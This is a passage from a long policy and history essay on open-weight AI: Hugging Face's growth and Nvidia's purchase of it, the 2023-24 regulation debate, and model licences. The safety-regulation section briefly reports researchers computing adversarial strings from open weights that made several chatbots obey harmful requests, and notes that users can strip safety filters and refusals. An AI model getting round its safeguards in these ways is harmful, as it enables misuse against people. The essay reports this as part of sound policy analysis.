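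The fall in data disclosure coincided with a change in the kinds of models people downloaded. In 2022 they mostly downloaded small models for searching and classifying text or images, many of them trained on well-known public datasets. By 2025 they were downloading far more chatbots and image generators, whose makers tend to keep their data private. The fall therefore doesn't show that the same developers became more secretive, but a typical user in 2025 did get less information about where a downloaded model came from. That year, for the first time, models without disclosed training data had more downloads than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition.

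### A community or a distribution channel

Hugging Face calls its users a community, but critics doubt that they work together much. Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk analysed the site in 2024. Of the about 348,000 models they examined, more than 70% had no downloads, and 1% received 99% of the downloads. Of the developers they mapped, 89% had not edited a model with anyone else. A few companies had made most of the models widely used in Spaces.

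David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader criticism in *Nature* the same year. They argued that publishing models does little by itself to redistribute power, because a few companies still control the computing power, much of the data and the main software tools. Openness can even help those companies, much as the leaked Google memo had described. Hugging Face largely fits this account. Google, Amazon and Nvidia all invested in it in 2023. Meta could distribute Llama worldwide through a site it didn't have to run, and unpaid hobbyists converted its models to run on many kinds of computer.

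The low collaboration figures are a good reason to doubt the word "community", but they are much weaker evidence about whether more people can develop AI. Suppose a teacher in Cardiff downloads a Qwen model, trains it on Welsh and publishes the result. She counts among the 89% because she has edited nobody else's files, yet she has done what Mostaque promised the Vietnamese, and she didn't need permission or a partner.

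Model size may be the more serious limit on access. The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median only rose from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are still of models that fit on an ordinary laptop, while a minority of users with expensive hardware download very large ones. Hugging Face gives everyone the same right to download Mistral Large 4, but a bank is much more likely than a teacher to have the hardware to run it.

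It is hard to say whether the mission statement caused any of this. A company that wanted only to grow would also have made uploading free and the card optional, since every compulsory question deters some uploads. The influence of the word "good" in the mission statement is easier to detect. Hugging Face hired the model card paper's lead author and published a template that asks about child safety, though answering is optional. A purely commercial site would have had little reason to do either.

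### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The figure looks like a joke, because 129303 is the number computers use for the hugging-face emoji. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) and wrote that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, had come to him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of $150 million and almost twice what Nvidia paid for its previous largest acquisition.

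Huang promised that the site would remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". It would host open models from every developer, and people could keep choosing their own software, cloud provider and chips. They would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or run models through it. He also used the language of democratization, writing that open weights broaden access to AI and help distribute leadership across companies, institutions and communities.

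Nvidia also has a commercial reason to welcome every model, at least for now, because it sells the most popular chips for running them and can profit whether people prefer Llama, Qwen or Mistral. This makes Huang's promise to do so quite believable. His promise to welcome every chip is harder to trust, because keeping it would help Nvidia's competitors. Stanciuc points out that Hugging Face works with rival hardware and that its neutrality is a large part of its appeal to 18 million users and 200,000 companies.

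An owner could also favour its own products without obviously breaking these promises. Nvidia could list its chips first on a menu, or fix problems on its own hardware sooner than on AMD's. Small defaults have mattered a great deal on this site, as the empty risk sections show. In his announcement, Huang mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation but doesn't discuss who will write the content rules or decide whether cards and gates stay optional.

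The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control over how AI models reach developers, and whether Nvidia could use the site against its competitors, according to a Reuters report of 28 October cited in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The questions accompany an investigation of Nvidia's business practices that began under President Biden. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

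Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD raised a similar worry. SchedMD makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers, and AI specialists feared losing open access to it. As with Hugging Face, Nvidia promised to keep it open. The Justice Department has also examined the SchedMD purchase, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the Reuters story.

People who dislike the new owner can move their models to another site, but leaving would be harder for a small developer whose users all search for models in one place. In Seger and colleagues' terms, Hugging Face widened the use and development of AI for millions of people, but governance stayed with the company's owners, who could sell it without asking those users. When Reuters reported the inquiry, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

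## The dispute over regulating open models, 2023 and 2024

Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Yann LeCun of Meta signed the same public letter in the autumn of 2023. Their companies disagreed about safety tuning and licences, but all three relied on the freedom to publish weights, and governments had begun to ask whether everyone should have that freedom. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring the US Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit the same week, which Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called an important moment in the debate.

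### Mozilla's letter and the fear of capture

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led the effort behind the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a letter that gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories admit that people can abuse open models, but say the same of closed ones and argue that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the idea that only tight corporate control can make AI safe "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They want independent researchers to study harms, regulators to have tools for monitoring large systems, and new companies to face fewer obstacles.

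The signatories reject the idea that corporate secrecy is enough by itself, but few people who worried about open models believed that. They don't name a bad law or ask anyone to publish a particular model, and they say they have different views on how developers should release open models. This vagueness probably helped the letter attract people with no models to sell, including the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the bias researcher Abeba Birhane. They signed alongside three people from Mistral and an investor from a16z, so commercial interest explains some of the signatures but not all.

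The signatories also warn that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power. This resembles the older worry about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In the AI version, the leading closed laboratories warn governments about catastrophes, governments respond by requiring audits and licences, and the cost falls hardest on the laboratories' challengers. A $2 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $2 billion, but two-thirds of the cash of a start-up with $3 million in the bank.

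A rule can favour closed models even if nobody lobbied for it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated material. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watermark all its output, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the watermark out. OpenAI could therefore comply with a law that made developers answerable for unmarked output, while Meta would find it nearly impossible. Kapoor and colleagues see the same problem in a liability proposal from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had complained to Zuckerberg about LLaMA.

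The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to read a proposed rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary. Most safety rules cost small firms proportionally more. Fire regulations, for example, favour hotels that can afford sprinklers. The same suspicion of self-interest applies to opponents of regulation, since Meta, Mistral and a16z all stood to save money if there were no rules. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was arguing for lighter treatment under the EU's AI Act in the same weeks.

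### Sharing influence without sharing weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, November 2023) argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because they might help people build biological weapons or attack power grids. It accepted that publishing models had so far done much more good than harm. Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, had also led the work on the four meanings of democratization.

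Their argument depends on flaws in models being harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. When a volunteer finds a bug in Linux, the repair may be a few lines of code, and most users want it. If a model helps users with a pathogen, correcting that may take long research, and anyone who likes the flaw can keep the old copy. Removing safeguards is much easier, and users could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code.

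Publishing one model can also make others easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to calculate strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues count this as a drawback of openness, but it also helped the closed laboratories learn of a weakness that a criminal might otherwise have found first.

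Seger and colleagues repeat that publishing weights opens up AI development much more than its governance. They add that the outsiders who gain are mostly other developers, who are fairly alike in income, gender and nationality. The company that released the model can also hire the best of them. Seger and colleagues also warn that publishing a dangerous model might "democratize the ability to cause significant harm".

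They propose other ways to reach the aims people cite for publishing weights, though most of these have fairly obvious weak points.

| Aim | What published weights do | Alternative | Weak point of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Anyone can test and retrain the model | Auditors, and rewards for reporting safety failures | The company may pick friendly auditors |
| Research | Researchers get full access | A special interface, or downloads for approved groups | The company decides what they can study, and copies may leak |
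| New products | Anyone can adapt the model | Reviewed plug-ins, or downloads for vetted customers | Developers need permission |
| Shared profits | Use is free and competition increases | Taxes, and pledges to give away windfall profits | Someone has to agree to pay |
| A public say in decisions | Very little | Citizens' assemblies, publicly chosen boards, regulation | Companies can ignore the first two and lobby over the third |

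They also recommend a new use for staged release. The developer would offer increasingly large versions through its own servers and watch how people used them. If it had to keep adding safeguards between stages, that would strongly suggest people would misuse an open version, since they could remove those safeguards. But rivals can take the developer's customers while it waits, unless regulation makes them wait too.

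Some of these methods already existed in 2023, with modest results. OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits to people who found safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but its own testers had already noticed most of the problems. Meta had run public deliberations on difficult policy questions, and OpenAI was funding experiments in democratic rule-making, but neither company had to follow the results. Seger and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, in which a trust run by randomly selected citizens would hold a "golden share" that could outvote all the others. This would be fully democratic, but shareholders would have to give up control of the company. Seger and colleagues therefore don't rely on companies to volunteer, and want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high. They concede that this brings back the risk of capture, and that companies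 might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage.

The two sides want many of the same things, and disagree mostly about whether access should be revocable. If a university studies a model through a company's interface, it can't continue its experiment once the company retires the model or revokes access because it dislikes the findings. Having the weights would let the university repeat the experiment indefinitely, but everyone else with the weights could also keep using the model, including people the company would have cut off. Unless somebody independent controls access, no arrangement can fully protect the university and still let the company cut off those people. Seger and colleagues suggest an independent body for this, but none existed at the time.

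### What marginal risk measures

Kapoor and colleagues tried to move the argument from principles to evidence. They proposed judging an open release by its *marginal risk*, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and existing technology. At least nine of the paper's 25 authors signed the Mozilla letter, and some of the 25 worked for Meta, Hugging Face or Mozilla's AI company.

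Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud, and 100 succeed using search engines, closed chatbots and existing open models. A developer then publishes a better model, most of the fraudsters switch to it, and 104 succeed. The new model's marginal contribution is four successful frauds, even though it was involved in most of the year's frauds. If banks then improve their filters and stop three of the additional four, its lasting contribution is one.

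A proper comparison has six steps. The researcher describes the attacker and the attack, establishes how much of the harm already happens, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including Seger's on cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't show by itself that open models have made things worse.

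Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security weaknesses, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. An older program on the chat service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images, but open models could learn a particular person's face and needed little skill to use. Models that run on a phone can't be recalled, so Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against versions made specially for this purpose, like those 404 Media later found on Hugging Face.

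The second case shows that an assessment of marginal risk doesn't always favour open models. The first case has held up less well. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically, but by 2026 Mistral was warning that its own open model might make attacks easier.

The two sides also disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before governments restrict publication. Seger and colleagues want a thorough risk assessment before a developer publishes, because nobody can undo the decision. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually was in 2024, developers could release a model under the first approach but would withhold it under the second.

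Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss harm that builds up over many releases. Suppose there are 100 successful frauds a year, and 18 models come out in succession, each raising that number by 4% over the level before it. Each increase is small, but together they raise the yearly total to about 203. A developer deciding alone has reason to look only at its own model's increase, because withholding one model would prevent only a few frauds. But a law could bind all 18 developers, so a legislature should count all 103 extra frauds, which it could do by comparing each new model with the tools available in some fixed year. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't identify dangers nobody has thought of, but they don't list this accumulation among its limits.

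### Monitoring instead of restriction

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, prepared the report Biden had ordered. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the government to "exercise great caution" about regulating open models (Mozilla, 2024). The NTIA published its findings on 30 July, a week after Zuckerberg's essay praising open source.

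NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and actively promoting openness. Restrictions could have included export controls, official review of licences, or compulsory staged release. The agency chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It gave several reasons:

- The evidence didn't show that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be. According to the report, no existing model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.
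- A ban would stop some of the research that could settle the question.
- Developers in other countries could publish similar models anyway, and American talent and investment might follow them.
- Some of the worst harms came from small models. People were making child sexual abuse images with models well below the 10 billion parameters at which the report's definition began.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in mid-2024, but NTIA itself described a weakness in the plan. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model. The agency proposed watching closed models for early warning, because open ones tended to match them within months or years. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". But it also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, which made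 the warning less useful.

NTIA also defined marginal risk more narrowly than Kapoor did, counting a risk only if it exceeded what closed models, other technology and already published weights made possible. If officials repeat that test after each release, the baseline rises every time, as it did with the 18 fraud models. The agency warned that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't justify distributing another, but its three conditions don't include that warning.

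Open-model advocates' influence on NTIA's reasoning is easy to document. The agency adopted marginal risk as its method, said commenters generally agreed with it, and quoted Kapoor and colleagues word for word, though the quoted passage is about the limits of open models, whose developers usually can't learn from users' conversations. The advocates' influence on the recommendation itself is plausible but harder to establish. NTIA said it based its findings largely on the consultation, but the United States had long tended to leave new technologies alone, and the agency might have recommended monitoring without Mozilla's letters.

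The language of spreading power appeared in an official report from NTIA, and it was bolder in the summary and press release than in the body. In the body, NTIA expected open weights to increase competition in applications but doubted that they would affect the most advanced models. In the summary, it wrote that they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". The press release from NTIA (2024) announced that it was "embracing openness".

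### How SB 1047 changed

California came closer to binding rules. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing such a model, developers would have to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million in damage, and put reasonable safeguards in place. They would also have to be able to shut the model down.

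The shutdown duty alarmed people who published weights, because no developer can switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to make this clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The June amendments did so, and MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links the change to open-model supporters' concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought the bill had meant this all along, but a company's lawyers would much rather rely on a law's text than on its author's intent.

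The same round of changes limited the bill to models costing more than $100 million to train. By then the bill also reserved a seat on the oversight board for the open-source community. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) told that community it could "rest easy", because its downloads wouldn't contain a kill switch. The June text covered only the derivatives a developer controlled, but in August Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, as saying that developers would have to halt "all derivative models".

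Further amendments came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists several of them as protections for open source. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to present the bill as friendly to open source, but the changes were specific. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower that figure. A hobbyist like Hartford could have kept removing refusals from models under that threshold. Many of the other August changes answered objections from Anthropic. Wiener said he had made "significant changes" for the open-source community earlier, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*.

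The amendments didn't remove the hardest problem, which was a developer's liability for what others did with its model. If Meta published a model large enough to be covered, somebody stripped out its safety tuning, and a third person used the result to attack a water system, then after August Meta would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the attack and it had failed to take reasonable care. But a careful developer would still have had to consider, before publishing, what the model could do without its refusals. In a letter quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected that this liability would harm open-source development. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models".

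The bill's opponents were right that the duty to assess models would weigh more heavily on open developers, who can't correct a mistake after release, but that is also the reason for the duty. Seger and colleagues had recommended much the same assessment, because a model that is safe only until someone retrains it isn't safe to publish. The AI Alliance predicted that the bill would freeze open AI at its 2024 level, though it acknowledged that no open model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations. The prediction was therefore about future models, and it was never tested because the bill never took effect.

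The Assembly passed the bill in late August by about three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024) never mentions open models. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in risky settings. He also wanted rules based on more evidence, which resembles the argument of Kapoor and NTIA, though he cites neither. His objection about size could have led to a law that open developers would like much less, since most of them make small models.

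OpenAI was among the companies that resisted the bill Newsom vetoed, as Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Its opposition does not fit easily with the theory of regulatory capture. If safety rules mainly protect the leading closed laboratories, OpenAI should have welcomed this one. However, an incumbent may like a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself and still prefer to have no rule. OpenAI's opposition also makes it hard to credit the veto to open-model advocates. Their objections changed the bill's text, but Newsom's message does not show that they defeated it.

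Wiener also used the language of concentrated power, but to argue for regulation. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations" that make critical decisions. Newsom appointed a group of experts to study the issue, and a year later he signed a narrower Wiener bill, SB 53, which turned some of the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

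SB 1047 would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster offering cheap access to researchers and start-ups. This was the most direct attempt in the four documents and the bill to share the ability to train new models, and it failed with the rest of the bill.

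## Licences: from listed forbidden uses to MIT and Apache

Neither the NTIA nor, in the end, California restricted what people could do with a downloaded model, so the main legal limits were those in developers' own licences. In 2022 a project whose members openly worried about a few companies controlling AI released its model with a long list of forbidden uses. By 2026 most of the popular open-weight models had no such list.

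### Thirteen forbidden uses, then eleven

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor and colleagues set out the idea of a licence that lets anyone use and change a model except for listed purposes. They used the language of democratization to argue for restricting users, saying that such licences could "democratize the definition of responsible use" because developers and the people who supply their data could set their own limits, alongside whatever governments did.

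BigScience (2022), the volunteer project that built BLOOM, listed forbidden uses in its Responsible AI License (RAIL) of May 2022. In the preamble, BigScience complains that "just a few companies/institutions" can develop large language models. The list at the end forbids 13 uses, including harassment, impersonation, exploiting minors, predicting who will commit a crime, giving medical advice, and publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The ban on medical advice is more debatable than the ban on exploiting minors, since it applies equally to a quack and to a nurse in a village with no doctor.

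The licence is also meant to bind people who never dealt with BigScience. Someone who retrains BLOOM may release the result under a new licence, but that licence must include the 13 bans as enforceable terms, and the same applies to anyone who builds on that version. The rule also covers new models trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. Free-software licences such as the GPL use a similar rule to keep later versions free.

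Stable Diffusion's licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), has nearly the same terms but only 11 bans. It lacks the bans on impersonation and undisclosed machine-made content, which were probably the most relevant to a program that can draw real people. The omission looks deliberate, because four days earlier BigScience had published a general version of its licence that kept both bans and gave deepfakes as an example of impersonation. Stable Diffusion's terms allowed people to make a fake picture of Boris Johnson dancing as long as they weren't using it to defame, harass or otherwise harm him.

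All three texts reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although nobody can do this to a file stored on someone else's computer. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the drafting, questions whether the drafters mainly wanted to stop misuse or to show concern about it.

RAIL licences still spread quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, found them on 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and on 24% in January 2024. The four developers they interviewed described a tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about how people would use it. Most adopters probably thought less about this tension, because image generation was the most common use of these licences and people who published an add-on for Stable Diffusion had to keep its licence terms. In May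 2023 Stability AI (2023) told Congress that it released models openly "to promote access for all" under what it called an "ethical use license", and evidently saw no conflict between the two.

### The Llama licence

Meta combined a list of forbidden uses with terms that protected its business. Its acceptable use policy, which the licence makes binding, forbids harassment, fraud, weapons development and military use, among other uses. Since Llama 2, a company with more than 700 million monthly users has needed Meta's permission to use the models. Meta counts those users when it releases a model, so a start-up that later passes the threshold can keep using that model without asking. The clause applies only to a handful of companies that were already huge, most of them Meta's rivals. It is hard to see a safety purpose in it, because companies that large are among the easiest to hold responsible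 for what they do.

In 2023 Meta barred people from using Llama's output to improve other companies' language models. A year later, with Llama 3.1, it allowed this if the resulting model's name began with "Llama". People who pass on a Llama model, changed or not, must also include the licence. With Llama 4 in 2025, Meta denied people and companies based in the European Union the rights to models that handle images, though they could still use products that others built with those models. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, suggests that this was a response to new regulation. The restriction seems inconsistent with Meta's promise to spread the benefits of AI around the world.

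### Who could sue, and whether anyone has

A developer could try to enforce these terms through copyright law or contract law. Copyright is stronger because it applies to anyone who copies a protected work without permission, including someone who never read the licence. But copyright protects what people create, and a training program sets a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that weights are probably functional objects that copyright doesn't cover, though no court has settled the question.

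A contract binds only people who agreed to it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that American courts are sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that nobody had to accept. Meta is better placed than BigScience to enforce its terms because its gate on Hugging Face makes users accept them before downloading, but people who get an ungated copy from another user may never have agreed to them.

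Even a developer that wins a contract case usually recovers only its own losses. If a man uses Llama to harass his neighbour, Meta loses very little, and the neighbour has no contract to sue under. Meta would also have to find out about the harassment, which happens on a computer it can't monitor.

By May 2025, no court had tested a ban on harmful uses. That month, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) wrote in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that the means of detecting violations were severely lacking, though they hoped that hidden marks in a model or its output might eventually help. Meta's takedown requests over the leaked LLaMA weights are the clearest case of enforcement, but they concerned copying rather than harmful use.

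In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta replied that the use was unauthorized and against its policy, but it could do little more. Within days, it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the policy's ban on military use. After that, the ban mostly restrained people who had no exemption and were willing to obey it.

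The other near-case involves a commercial term. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, requires large commercial products that use its model Kimi K2.5 to display the model's name. Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, built a model on K2.5 and reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, against a monthly threshold of $20 million. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog and not the strongest source, calls Cursor's compliance an "unresolved" question. This may be partly because the clause is unclear. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?* on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, had asked whether the same clause in an earlier Kimi licence would require a model to carry Kimi's name if Kimi was used only to clean that model's data.

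Many people ignore licences without any dispute. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compares 320,065 fine-tuned models with their base models. About 15% had a different licence from the base model, and most of these changes were from restrictive terms, such as those of Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive ones. Apache 2.0 and MIT were the most common replacements for the Gemma licence. The *Gemma Terms of Use* required people to include its use restrictions in any later agreement, so many of these uploaders probably broke the terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models into finished software and found that developers replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms in 35.5% of the moves from model to software. BigScience had designed its bans to pass from each model to the next, but this works only if the next developer copies them.

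An unenforced licence can still have some effect, as the first LLaMA licence probably did on companies with lawyers. Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) that a policy may encourage responsible use by itself.

### What the Open Source Initiative requires

On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition after about two years of consultation. McDuff and colleagues describe the effort as partly a response to the spread of licences like OpenRAIL. To secure the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, the developer must provide:

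- the weights, under terms that preserve those freedoms;
- the complete code for training and running the system, under an approved open-source licence;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, including where to get any data that is public or for sale.

The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself. Hospital records, for example, may be legal to train on and illegal to share.

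The refusal to allow limits on use comes from the Initiative's older definition for software, which forbids discrimination against any "field of endeavor". One reason for the rule is that a typical program combines parts from hundreds of authors, and if each author banned the uses they disapproved of, the user would have to obey every ban. Another objection to such limits is that the people who write them have no public mandate. Neither BigScience's volunteers nor Meta's lawyers were elected, and the law already forbids fraud and harassment. These arguments are quite convincing for ordinary software, but less so for harmful uses that are not yet illegal, which were the main reason to write licences with use limits. McDuff and colleagues had argued in 2024 that licences could restrict such uses until legislators caught up.

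When the Initiative tested its definition, five models passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM also failed, although Solaiman had given it as the example of a release with every component published. The Initiative thought BLOOM could pass with different legal terms, so the obstacle was the list of forbidden uses in BLOOM's licence.

Meta rejected the definition. A spokesperson said that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions don't capture the complexity of today's models. Models do differ from software, but Meta also had its own reasons to object. It called Llama open source, it kept its training data private while authors were suing it over books, and EU law regulates open-source models less strictly.

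Other critics thought the definition was too lenient. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, record many complaints that it doesn't require open data. The Free Software Foundation said in the same month that it couldn't call a machine-learning application free unless all its training data was free. These critics have a good point about the freedom to study a model, since a researcher can't tell from a description of a dataset which pages a model learned a particular slur from. But under their rule, no model trained on private medical records could be open source. The Open Source Initiative chose a compromise and has kept to it. Version 1.0 was still on its website in November 2026, when the Initiative published *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026).

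### Openwashing

*Openwashing* means calling a model open when most of what went into it is closed. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University made the best-known case that this was common. In 2024 they surveyed 45 text and image generators that their makers presented as open, and graded each on 14 features, such as its training data, code, weights, documentation and licence. BloomZ, a version of BLOOM, did well, but many systems from large companies offered little beyond the weights.

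DataEthics.eu, which summarizes the survey, calls Meta "a master of washing" because it kept describing Llama as open source. It credits Mistral with switching to the term "open weight", although Liesenfeld accused Mistral of openwashing again over a later model. Paris, Guo and Moon note in *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* that the "open source" label can bring companies lighter duties under the EU's AI Act, and that the lack of an agreed definition lets interested parties define the term to their own advantage. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared that regulators would look only at the licence, which is easy to check, and let companies keep quiet about their data.

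The charge of openwashing is fair when a company hides its data. It is less fair as a criticism of limits on use. Meta and BigScience both restricted use, though BigScience hid very little. Grading each feature separately distinguishes these problems, whereas a single label like "open source" conflates them.

A company can drop its limits on use much more easily than it can publish its training data. Replacing a custom licence with Apache 2.0 takes an afternoon and wins praise from developers, while publishing the data may invite lawsuits and help competitors. So if critics demand both, a company has good reason to change the licence and keep the data secret, which is roughly what happened. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Initiative asks for. Fully open models exist, such as Apertus, from Swiss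 public institutions, but they are not the ones most people download.

### The licences of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that listed forbidden uses. A month later it released DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such list. By July 2025 Willison thought the best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's Qwen models that month had Apache 2.0 licences, and those of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had MIT licences. In August OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, adding only a short policy in which it asks users to obey the law.

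Google used its own licence terms for Gemma until 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that developers already understand this licence, and speaks of making AI accessible "so that everyone can innovate and grow". Google had also offered the earlier Gemma models to the public, under terms that banned sexual chatbots, among other things.

Nvidia announced in May 2026 that future models in Nemotron and three other model families would use OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) counts 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under the licence. An earlier Nvidia licence ended users' rights if they disabled a model's safety guardrail without adding a similar one. This was one of the few licence terms that directly protected safeguards, and OpenMDW has no similar term.

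Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found permissive licences on 61.4% and a policy on acceptable use for only 21.2%. Alibaba has written a usage policy for Qwen, but Qwen's model cards don't mention it. Even if they did, the policy would be difficult to enforce under Apache 2.0, because the licence grants broad rights to everyone, lists every condition for passing a model on, and doesn't require anyone to accept further terms.

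Licences still contain restrictions, but their purpose has changed, most clearly in Moonshot AI's latest licence, *Kimi-K3*. Published with the model's weights in July 2026, it lists no harms and requires only that users follow applicable laws. But a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. The newsletter Interconnected calls that figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

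| Licence | Forbidden harms | Limits on business | What derived models must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM's RAIL, 2022 | 13 listed uses | None | The same 13 bans |
| Stable Diffusion's OpenRAIL-M, 2022 | 11 listed uses | None | The same 11 bans |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | A long use policy | Meta's permission above 700 million monthly users | Meta's licence and the name "Llama" |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | None | Credits and notices |
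| Kimi K3, 2026 | None, beyond obeying the law | An agreement for most hosting companies, and the model's name on large products | Moonshot's notices |

Other developers have also restricted commercial use. Mistral's coding model Devstral 2, released in December 2025, cannot be used by any company with revenue above $20 million a month. According to BestHub, a minor trade site, the Chinese company MiniMax bars all commercial use of its model M2.7 without written permission. Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open also came with commercial limits.

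### Openness or competition

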